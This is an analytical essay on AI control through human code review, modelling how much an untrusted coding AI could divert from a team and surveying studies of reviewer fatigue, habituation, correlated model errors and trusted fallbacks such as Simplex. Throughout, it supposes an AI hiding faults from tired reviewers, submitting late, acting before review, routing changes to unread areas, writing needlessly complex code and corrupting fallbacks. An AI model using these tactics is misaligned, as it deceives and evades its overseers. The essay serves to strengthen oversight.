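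If the AI starts by asking for everything, a team that wants 60% refuses, because it expects the AI to come down to 80%. If the AI instead starts by offering slightly less than 20%, a team that wants 40% accepts, because that is better than nothing. A team that wants 60% is about as far from its ideal with this offer as with 100%, so it is willing to refuse and wait. The refusal reveals that the team wants 60%, and the AI can then insist on the complete rewrite without risking rejection by a team that wants less. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call this leapfrogging. In this example, it works better for the AI than simply offering 80% if the AI thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the team wants 60%.

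Leapfrogging works only when one reviewer would refuse an offer that a less accommodating reviewer accepts. It can't work with pure diversion, because every reviewer prefers to lose less and would accept a low first demand. Concerns about administrator rights or hidden costs are mostly about pure diversion. Leapfrogging can happen in disagreements over a project's scope or design, where a team that turns down a modest plan as too timid may get a far more ambitious one next.

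### Which case fits a language model

When a reviewer sends the same request to a language model in a new session, the session has no record of the rejection, and the answers differ mainly because the model picks its words partly at random. This resembles the search rule, except that the attempts also share everything the model learned in training. A more realistic description splits each version's value into a part common to all versions and a random part. Suppose that a tendency to take broad permissions lowers the value of every version by 30, so that X varies between 0 and 70 instead of 0 and 100. At a cost of 2 per attempt, R drops from 80 to about 53, barely above the 50 that the team gets from its own engineers. More attempts help the team avoid bugs but don't change the broad permissions.

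Diamond's argument fits if the model also knows the team's position and uses it. A model that sees only a short request has little information about that position, but an agent that can read the team's calendar, its contract with the database supplier and its messages about the launch could estimate r quite well in every session. If the reviewer instead says no within the same conversation, the model can learn from the refusal, as the proposer does in sequential veto bargaining. Even then, the next offer may not be better. Oregon's school officials barely changed budgets that voters had rejected.

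A team can find out which description fits by experimenting before it has a deadline. It might ask for 20 versions in new sessions and count how many keep the administrator rights. If 14 keep them, the team can expect a version without them after three or four attempts. If all 20 keep them, the true rate is probably above 86%, and asking again is a poor way to get rid of them. The team can't tell from the count whether the AI has a habit or an aim, but it doesn't need to know that to decide whether to ask again.

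To test whether the AI is using the team's position, the team could vary what it says about its fallback while keeping the task and the time allowed the same. Half the requests might say that engineers have nearly finished a hand-written version, and the other half that nobody is free to write one. If the AI's versions are independent attempts, they should be equally good in both groups. If the AI follows the proposer model, it would offer better code when the stated fallback is better, and its versions would cluster just above what the team would accept in each case. Varying only the stated cost of another attempt would be less useful, because neither the search rule nor Diamond's argument predicts that the AI's versions would change.

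A third experiment compares output from new sessions with second versions that the AI writes in the same conversation after its first is rejected without explanation. If the second versions are better on the disputed point, the AI is responding to rejection, and a team with time to spare gains by holding out. These experiments can only measure flaws that the team can see, and a capable model might recognise them as tests. Using real requests, and checking the results against code that the team has already examined closely, would make the tests harder to recognise.

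## Reviewer fatigue and overload

A team that asks for 20 versions of the migration code has to read all 20. Unlike the reviewer in most of the examples so far, someone who has already read thirty changes that day reads less carefully and finds refusing more tiring than approving.

A reviewer can approve an output with one click, but to reject it they have to find out what is wrong, explain it clearly enough for the AI or a colleague to act on, then wait for another version and read that too. This extra work adds to the AI's leverage, just as an engineer's dread of rewriting the code by hand does. If a tired reviewer minds the work as much as a loss of 5, the AI can divert 55 instead of 50.

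A tired reviewer also notices less, and the effective reversion point doesn't limit losses that nobody notices. Suppose a hidden fault would gain the AI's side 200 at the team's expense, and the reviewer has a chance E of noticing it. The AI can openly take 50 and be sure of acceptance, or hide the fault and gain (1 − E) × 200 on average, which is more than 50 whenever E is below 75%. Hiding the fault would gain an average of 40 against a rested reviewer who notices 80% of such faults and 80 against a tired one who notices 60%, so the AI does better to hide it only when the reviewer is tired.

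This assumes that the AI loses nothing when the reviewer catches it, and that a team which finds no fault believes there is none. Under these assumptions, a better fallback can even leave the team worse off. If the team eliminates the whole rejection cost, r rises from 50 to 70 and the AI can openly take only 30, so it gains more by hiding the fault, even from the rested reviewer. The team then rejects the code four times in five and gets 70, but one time in five it accepts code worth −100. It averages 36, compared with the 50 it got before eliminating the rejection cost. The calculation changes if the team stops using an AI after one discovery, because hiding a fault then also risks the AI's future gains.

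A high rejection cost can itself make reviewers read less. Suppose a flaw lowers the code's value to the team from 100 to 60, and let r be the value to the team of rejecting the code. If r is 70, a reviewer who finds the flaw gains 10 for the team by rejecting. If r is 50, the reviewer merges the code anyway, and the time spent finding the flaw was wasted. Careless reading before a deadline may therefore be a response to the rejection cost, and it is hard to tell this apart from tiredness in records of what reviewers did.

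### Formal and real authority

In a standard economic model, someone with the right to refuse can lose control by knowing too little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its examples include company boards that formally answer to shareholders but in practice often answer to top executives, and executives who rubber-stamp the projects of the divisions below them.

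In the model, a principal (the reviewer) and an agent (the AI) can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look identical at first, and for each party at least one would be very bad. The agent learns what all the projects are worth with probability e, which depends on his effort. The principal learns this with probability E. Paying more attention raises E, but it also raises the burden on her, g(E), ever more steeply. Her favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree.

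If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not, and the agent recommends a project, she approves it. Doing nothing is worth zero to her, a project picked blindly could be a disaster, and the agent's choice is worth αB on average. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

Being informed gets her B instead of the αeB that she could expect by relying on the agent. She adds attention until the gain from a little more of it equals its cost:

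(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

where g′ is the marginal cost of attention. She reads less if the agent's interests are close to hers or if he usually knows what he is recommending.

Now give her m identical subordinates and let the cost depend on her total attention, mE. The condition becomes

(1 − αe)B = g′(mE).

If the cost is quadratic, g(x) = kx²/2 for some constant k, then g′(mE) = kmE and E = (1 − αe)B/(km). With e held fixed, her total attention stays the same however many subordinates she has, so doubling m halves E. For example, with B = 100, α = 0.5, e = 0.8 and k = 75, she is informed about 80% of the proposals when she has one agent, 40% when she has two, and 20% when she has four. If being informed means noticing the hidden fault in the migration code, adding a second agent is enough to make hiding it worthwhile.

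In the full model, e is not fixed. An agent whose principal is less likely to overrule him has more reason to look for good projects, so e rises, and the principal then reads even less. Aghion and Tirole regard the extra initiative as a benefit, and show that a firm does best to hire more subordinates than would be profitable if everyone's effort were fixed, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere. The loss of control carries over to a coding AI, but the benefit probably doesn't, because the AI has no obvious reason to try less hard when a person might overrule it.

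The model also has solutions in which the principal gives all her attention to some subordinates and none to the rest. A reviewer does something similar if she reads every change to the payment system but approves changes to internal tools without reading them. An AI that knew this could put the changes it wanted approved in the internal tools.

The principal would approve unread proposals even if rejecting them were free, provided she expected to gain by it. This is reasonable when the agent's favourite project is merely second best for her, but α could be negative for an untrusted AI, and she should then refuse whatever she has not understood. A rejection cost lowers the α she requires. If the migration code is worth 100α to the team on average when nobody has read it, the team should approve it unread if α is at least 0.5, whereas α would have to be at least 0.7 if rejecting were free.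 By the same arithmetic, a team that would accept a riskier output in the week of a deadline will also accept one it knows less about.

### Urgency and work already begun

Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who starts investigating only when the proposal arrives. The proposed product will be obsolete after time T, and every day she spends checking is a day without sales. She decides in advance how long she will check before approving whatever the agent proposed. The shorter T is, the sooner she stops checking, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves without checking.

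This gives an agent with a self-serving project a reason to submit it late. Aghion and Tirole point out that lateness could then become a warning sign and draw more scrutiny, though they don't analyze this formally. When a person submits late, there are usually many possible innocent explanations. There are fewer for a coding AI that normally finishes such jobs in an hour, so a reviewer could reasonably look harder at an unexplained delay, as far as the deadline allows.

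Their other extension concerns work that starts without approval. The principal can stop it later, but reversing it costs c. She then steps in only when the better project would gain her more than c. If the gain would be smaller, she lets the agent's choice stand, even though she has read everything and knows it is worse. Suppose the AI may run its migration first and have it reviewed afterwards. Once other programs rely on the new database, removing the administrator rights might cost 35, so the team would leave them in place unless the rights did more damage than that. An agent that acts before review creates part of the rejection cost just by doing its job.

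### Faults that reviewers let through

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether users notice dangerous commands from Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

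Refusing a prompt takes about as much effort as approving it, so these figures mostly measure missed faults. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue or habit, though testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment with none of their own code at risk. Poor results for human review also helped Anthropic justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. People may read a complete change to their own software more carefully than the fiftieth request for permission to run a command.

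Anthropic's data from ordinary use fit the experiment's results. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work. The high approval rate is partly justified because most commands are harmless, and a plan gives people more to disagree about. Users also see plans before anything is built, when rejecting one wastes little work. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from attention and how much from the ease of rejecting a plan. Users had also removed some of the review. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

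Adding reviewers might help less than their number suggests, because each can leave the reading to the others. If five people each had an independent 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous command, at least one would catch it about 52% of the time, but people who rely on one another might do worse. Aghion and Tirole find that when several principals share the gains from a project and the burden of attention rises with its square, adding principals makes it less likely that any of them is informed.

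Knowing that AI helped write the code does not necessarily make reviewers more alert. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether a note with the code said that its author had used AI. The note made no detectable difference to how the engineers, nearly all of whom used AI to write code themselves, rated the code or its author. They rated the same code higher when its supposed author was a principal engineer instead of a junior one, so AI-written code might also be rated higher when it is submitted under a senior colleague's name.

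Some of the engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and Butler and colleagues eventually made at least one comment compulsory. An engineer who left none may have missed the bug, or may have seen it and not bothered to write it down in an experiment where nothing depended on the answer.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues is a more direct test because it recorded decisions. As *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, while labelling a revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect. An AI trying to get a fault past review would therefore gain by making its code complicated, which would also make the fault harder to remove.

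### What it costs to object

Discussions on GitHub partly show how much effort an objection takes. Developers there submit changes as pull requests, and a project's maintainers merge or reject them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) counted the rounds of discussion after a human review. Reviews of human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, and reviews of AI-generated code averaged 11.8% more, or about 1.97. This suggests that rejecting AI-generated code takes slightly more effort. The difference may be an underestimate, because when a reviewer expects a long argument and approves the code instead, the avoided argument isn't counted.

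A round of review may also take more thought when no person wrote the code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then built a causal theory from the result. Many practitioners complained that nobody could tell them why AI-written code was the way it was. Reviewers had to work out what the code was meant to do before they could judge whether it did it. The theory also links heavy workloads to shallower reading, and shallower reading to missed faults. One practitioner said that an engineer with 200 AI-written changes to review in a work cycle of a few weeks would be "skimming, not reading".

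Agarwal and colleagues treat these accounts as arguments to test, not as measurements. Some of the texts came from companies that sell review tools, and some may have been written by AI. But the theory is useful here because it separates how deeply a reviewer reads from how motivated they are, and an unmotivated reviewer may see a fault and let it go.

For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 78% had seen an increase in the number needing review, including 58% who had seen a moderate or significant increase. Respondents often described an unequal exchange, and one objected to a submission that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to the reviewer of finding out what a change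 is for, whether anyone has tested it properly and who will maintain it after it is merged.

Many respondents had found ways to refuse with less effort. Two thirds wanted automated tests to pass before they would start reviewing an AI-written change, and about half postponed very large changes that weren't split into parts. Some had stopped writing detailed explanations for low-effort submissions and sent a standard reply asking for tests and context. In the model's terms, they were lowering c by handing the work of explanation back to the submitter. A maintainer with no deadline can do this easily, but the migration team would still have to move its records by Friday after sending a standard reply on Thursday.

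The survey measures reviewers' beliefs about their work, not the hours they lose. For a change that reorganises code without altering what it does, 52% said they were likely to accept a human's version without further explanation once the tests passed, against 20% for an AI's version. This comparison is biased because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned the lack of further human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of authorship.

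### How much agents' code gets read

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looked for visible signs of review on 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61.4%. Other AI agents were the only reviewers of about 23%, and people visibly took part in reviewing 15.9%.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. In projects with pull requests from both humans and agents, people took part in reviewing about the same share of each (30.8% of those by humans and 30.1% of those by agents). But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI, such as an order to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on work by humans. A person busy steering an agent may be doing less independent checking,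 although Duma and colleagues didn't measure review quality.

Having AI agents do some of the reading saves time. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects and finds that AI agents' involvement in review is associated with faster decisions, but not with better review quality. Faster decisions make another round of review shorter, but they don't reduce the number of missed faults if the agents overlook what people would have overlooked.

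*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how reviewers change with experience. It covers 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenths, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code dropped from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and just over a quarter became less so.

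The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think that pull requests spent longer in a queue and that people then spent less time on each one, but they had no record of when anyone was reading.

Yu and colleagues attribute the rise in approvals to habituation, with reviewers checking less after many uneventful approvals. Another possible explanation is that the agents' code improved and deserved more approvals, since all four agents in the study received updates in 2025. Yu and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence against this. The typical size of the pull requests didn't change, so later ones were probably no easier to check. Individual reviewers approved more as they reviewed more agent changes, and the calendar date explained almost nothing beyond that. Among people who reviewed code from more than one agent, the rise was also similar for three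 different agents.

This evidence is inconclusive because each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Updates to all the agents could also produce similar rises in approval for all of them. Yu and colleagues also compared human-written pull requests in the same projects, whose approval rate fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June while the rate for agents rose. This rules out a general drift towards leniency, but the same pattern would be expected if only the agents were improving.

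Yu and colleagues put most weight on the comments, arguing that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But a comment usually records an objection, and better code gives reviewers less to object to. Reviews that approve a change also tend to need fewer comments than reviews that don't, so it is unsurprising that the reviewers whose approval rose most also commented less. Approval rose with experience, but they have not shown that reviewers were missing more faults, and they acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. Their data also can't distinguish a reviewer who missed a fault from one who saw it but didn't think rejecting the change was worth another round of review, since both leave the same record.

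Which of these explanations is right matters more for judging the reviewers than for assessing the risk from an untrusted AI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with good reason to trust the agent also reads less. Months of sound work would lower E whether reviewers had become careless or had correctly updated their opinion of the AI, and a fault the AI hid afterwards would be more likely to pass review.

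Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, over half of the merged pull requests by agents in their sample had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests by humans. They present this as the opposite of habituation, but both could be happening. Somebody may now review more of the changes, while experienced reviewers look less closely at each one.

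The review may also not be independent. In the same sample, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person who examined 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for pull requests by humans. If that developer counts as a reviewer, agents' work gets more independent review than people's work does, and if not, it gets less. That developer often has the most to lose from a rejection.

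### Why reviewers still reject so much AI code

Reviewers still reject many agent-written pull requests, so overload does not simply lead them to approve everything. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,799 agent-written pull requests that showed signs of human review and found that maintainers had rejected 3,620 of them, or 37%. In a different sample, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's.

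Many of these rejections had little to do with the code. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as someone else having already made the change or the pull request being only a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. If the sample is representative, maintainers rejected about 13% of all human-reviewed pull requests for a clear fault in the agent's work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* attributes most rejections to the project's circumstances.

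The unexplained rejections suggest that refusing had little downside for the maintainers. An open-source maintainer can close an unwanted pull request without a word, and the project stays as it was. F is high and c is close to zero, and the model predicts that reviewers will be demanding under those conditions. A 37% rejection rate there is therefore poor evidence of what the migration team would do on a Thursday. It also doesn't show that reviewers notice most faults, since changes with unnoticed faults are counted among the merged ones. Of 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 79.1% had no visible request for changes and no corrections by a reviewer, though some of that code was presumably fine as it stood.

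METR came closer to measuring what careful reviewers find when rejecting a change has no consequences for them. It asked four maintainers of three well-known open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests as they normally would, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The decisions were hypothetical, so they didn't delay any release. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a comparison set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so METR adjusted its results for how strict they were. Most of the AI-written changes had passed automated tests, but even after the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of those that passed.

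Reviewers rejected some changes over style or local conventions, and others because the code broke something else or didn't solve the problem. Good reviewers can evidently find a lot that automated tests miss. But the changes were small, the AI had no chance to respond to criticism, and the newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025, so the proportion is probably out of date. METR's figure is best read as the rejection rate of people with time to read and no reason to give in. It doesn't measure how many of the same faults those people would have missed, or noticed and accepted, at the end of a long day with a release waiting.

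Reviewers say they are stricter with AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman et al.) reports that 19.4% of respondents would block a human's pull request if they still had doubts about it, and 43.9% would block an AI's. The label in the Microsoft experiment produced no difference close to this size. People may be stricter when an AI has written most of a change than when it has only helped. They may also overestimate how strict they would be, since blocking a change in a survey doesn't cost them anything, while blocking the migration code costs the team 20.

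## Trusted fallback generators

The team loses 20 by blocking the migration code, largely because nobody has prepared a replacement. Suppose the team had a trusted fallback generator, which is another source of the same kind of work that the team has good reason to think is not working against it. This might be two engineers who have rehearsed the migration, an older AI model, or an ordinary export tool. The fallback will usually be weaker than the AI whose code is under review.

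If the fallback's code is worth F = 85 to the team, and rejecting the AI's code to use it costs c = 5, r rises from 50 to 80 and the most the AI can divert falls from 50 to 20. Half of the improvement comes from better replacement code and half from getting it sooner. The remaining 20 is the AI's advantage over the fallback (15) plus the cost of switching (5).

### A fallback that nobody uses

An AI that knows the team's position will offer code that leaves the team with 80. The team accepts, and the fallback never runs. The fallback then looks like waste in the accounts, so a manager may well cut it. The AI would then divert 30 more from the next job. The team would still accept everything, so the approval record wouldn't show what the team had lost by cutting the fallback.

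An AI that diverts by habit doesn't adjust to the team's position, so the fallback helps only if the team uses it. If the habit reduces the value of the AI's code by 40, to 60, a team with r = 50 accepts the code, while a team with r = 80 rejects it and ends up 20 better off. If the habit reduces the value by only 15, to 85, both teams accept the code.

Let p be the chance that the AI would divert as much as it can. Keeping the fallback ready is then worth up to 30p per job, because it saves 30 if the AI diverts and nothing if it doesn't. At p = 10% that is 3, or $3,000. A team with ten such jobs a year could justify spending $20,000 a year on a fallback if it thought p was above about 7%. A fallback also protects against outages and honest failures, and for many teams that will be the better argument for funding one.

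These savings apply only to losses that the team can see. A higher r also gives the AI more reason to hide a fault, as in the earlier example. With r = 80, the AI gains by hiding that fault unless the reviewer notices at least 90% of such faults, up from 75% with r = 50. A team that improves its fallback therefore needs to inspect the code better too.

### Where a fallback could come from

A company trusts its engineers because it has watched them work, can ask them to explain themselves and can hold them responsible. But they are slow, and they lose practice when an AI does the job every time. A team could have them write a rough migration script every few months and test it on a copy of the database. This keeps the script usable and the engineers in practice, but it fails if the engineers leave or if they maintain the script with the same AI whose output the team wants to be able to reject.

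A team can trust an existing system after years of use, and can fall back on it immediately because it is already running. But somebody may be able to switch it off, as the old database's supplier can on Friday. It may also lack what the new product needs. If the AI has permission to change the old system while building the new one, the team's fallback depends on the AI leaving the old system intact.

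An older or smaller AI model can deliver work within hours. People have had longer to find its faults, and a less capable model is probably less able to pursue an aim of its own unnoticed. This is a weak basis for trust, since the game-playing agent that ran past the coin was far simpler than any language model and still learned the wrong goal. An older model from the same supplier may also share the newer one's habits, and it will fail at some jobs that the newer one can do.

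Conventional software, such as a database vendor's export tool, runs in minutes. People trust it because it has been used for a long time or, if it is formally verified, because a mathematical proof shows that it meets its specification. The proof doesn't cover requirements that nobody wrote down. The program also does only one fixed job, so an export tool might copy every table correctly but leave the team to convert the records to the new format.

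For the migration team, the values might look like this:

| Fallback | F | c | r | Most the AI can divert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared engineers | 70 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Engineers with a rehearsed script | 85 | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| Old database on a rolling contract | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Older AI model | 80 | 5 | 75 | 25 |
| Vendor's export tool | 65 | 2 | 63 | 37 |

These figures are illustrative, but they suggest why a poor fallback can be worth having. The export tool's result is worth less than code that unprepared engineers write by hand, but it puts the team in a stronger position because it is ready by Friday.

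### Recovery blocks and Simplex

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, because they needed to use complicated programs that nobody could fully check. Earlier methods for handling faults dealt mostly with hardware failures. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978; first published in 1975) addressed design faults that remain in finished software, using a method called the recovery block.

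A programmer writes several versions of a routine and ranks them. The system saves its state, runs the top-ranked version and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state and tries the next version, reporting an error only if every version fails. The later versions are less efficient, so performance declines in steps, as Alsarraj (2025) explains in *Software Fault Tolerant*. Many implementations add a watchdog timer, so a version that takes too long also fails.

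Saving the state before an AI acts can lower the cost of rejecting its work. In the earlier example, the AI ran its migration before anyone had reviewed it, and undoing the administrator rights cost 35 because other programs had come to rely on the new database. If the team copies the old database before the run and holds those programs back until after the review, a rejection costs little more than restoring the copy.

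The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs a complex program with a simple one that engineers have proved correct or tested thoroughly. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system keeps the safety of the simple program and gains the features of the complex one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow program, BubbleSort, but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. A verified checker then checks whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, BubbleSort sorts the list instead.

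The system always sorts correctly, no matter who wrote the fast program. Its worst-case performance depends on BubbleSort, so engineers can improve it by replacing BubbleSort with a faster verified program. The effective reversion point has the same role in accept-or-reject review as BubbleSort has here, except that a sorted list is easy to check completely and migration code is not.

An aircraft's control system often can't tell whether a command is correct either. Simplex therefore rejects any command that might put the aircraft in a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover, and accepts the rest without confirming that they are correct. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a backup based on Boeing 747 control laws that had been in use for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

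A migration has a similar range, measured in days. If the fallback takes five days, the team can safely try the AI's code until five days before the contract ends.

### What makes a fallback usable

Sha lists three properties that engineers need to verify: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, the simple one runs on time, and it then works correctly. All three also apply to AI review. A fallback that doesn't work lies below the threat threshold, like the budgets that were too small for some Oregon districts to open their schools.

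Simplex switches to the simple controller automatically, but a human reviewer can choose the fallback only if they know it exists. Oregon's voters, for example, apparently did not know about state aid. A fairly easy remedy is to show the reviewer the fallback's expected value, its delivery time and the date of its last successful test.

It is harder to ensure that the complex component can't corrupt the fallback when that component is an AI that works across a company's systems. An AI that can edit the fallback script, its tests or its documentation can lower F without anyone noticing until they need the fallback. The safest arrangement is to give the AI no write access to any of them.

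A fallback can be independent without working in a completely different way. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, reports that splitting development effort among diverse versions can improve or reduce reliability. A simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions going matters more than diversity, so a plain script that moves the records with minimal permissions may be a better fallback than a second sophisticated AI.

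### Whether a rival's model makes the same mistakes

A second sophisticated AI is still a tempting fallback because its output is closer in quality to the first AI's than any other fallback's. How much it raises r depends on how often it repeats the fault that led to the rejection. Suppose the second AI's code is worth 85 without that fault and 40 with it, switching subtracts 5, and there is no time for a third attempt. If the second AI has the fault 20% of the time, whether or not the first AI does, its code is worth 76 on average and r is 71. If it has the fault 60% of the time when the first AI does, the average after a rejection for that fault is 58 and r is 53.

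*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured such repetition by redoing a 1986 experiment. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-launch program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron and colleagues gave the task to five coding-agent systems running 23 models. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed 200 entry tests, and each of these then ran on a million random inputs.

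Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. At least two of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Pairs of faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 cases (55%) when they came from different agent systems, and in 34 of 52 cases (65%) when they came from the same one. Many had made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent system therefore helped only a little when both programs were faulty, although a team that switched would have had a fair chance of getting a program with no fault.

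In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Having three programs vote on each answer raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, only 43% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when all three programs came from one model. The choice of models made a difference, but prompting for a different approach made almost none. The size of the effect may not carry over to other models and problems, because most of the models were small or old by late 2026 and the researchers had chosen problems that were neither very easy nor very hard.

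Models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

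*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A weaker model's errors may be more independent of a leading model's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judged which of two answers was better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different suppliers and 0.40 between different Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. If this held for code, an older or smaller model would be a better fallback than its scores suggest. However, the experiment doesn't identify the cause, and judging answers is a different task from writing a migration.

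A model's developer is a poor guide to which other models share its errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model, from different developers, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, compared with about 0.9 among several other leading models. A team considering a particular pair should test both models on some of its own past jobs and count how often they share a fault.

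Models can also share errors without sharing aims, and none of these studies measured diversion. A rival supplier has no reason to write code that calls the first supplier's paid services, so its model protects the team well against that kind of diversion. It may protect much less against code with broad permissions if both models learned to write such code in training.

### How far behind the available models are

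An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. These models are obvious fallback candidates because no supplier can withdraw a copy that a team already holds. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

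Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. The lag is longer in some areas, such as cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to the public ones. A company's own work is more like a private benchmark than a public one. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is three to four months on familiar kinds of work and six to ten on unusual or specialised work. AI laboratories that use their own unreleased models face a larger gap if they fall back on any outside model.

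The AI's leverage depends on the gap between the models on the particular job, and a lag in months is a poor guide to that gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete about half the time. It concludes that open and closed models can both do tasks that would take a person under eight hours, but that so far only closed models can do tasks of eight to twelve hours. If the migration is a six-hour job, the open model's code may be as good as the AI's, in which case F is 100 and, with c = 5, the AI can divert only 5. If it is a ten-hour job that the open model usually fails, the team must again rely on its unprepared engineers, and the AI can divert 50.

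Sha's two sorting programs differ in the same way. At a billion comparisons a second, BubbleSort sorts a thousand items in under a thousandth of a second, so refusing the fast program adds no noticeable delay. For a million items, BubbleSort takes about eight minutes, while a fast program takes a small fraction of a second.

The newsletter Interconnects AI observes that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. An organisation that always gives its newest AI the hardest work it can handle may therefore never improve its position on that work, however quickly its fallback improves, though its position on last year's work is much better.

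The cost of running a fallback is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, and by 66% in the first quarter after a model reaches it. So a fallback three months behind might cost about a third of what the leading model cost at the same score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

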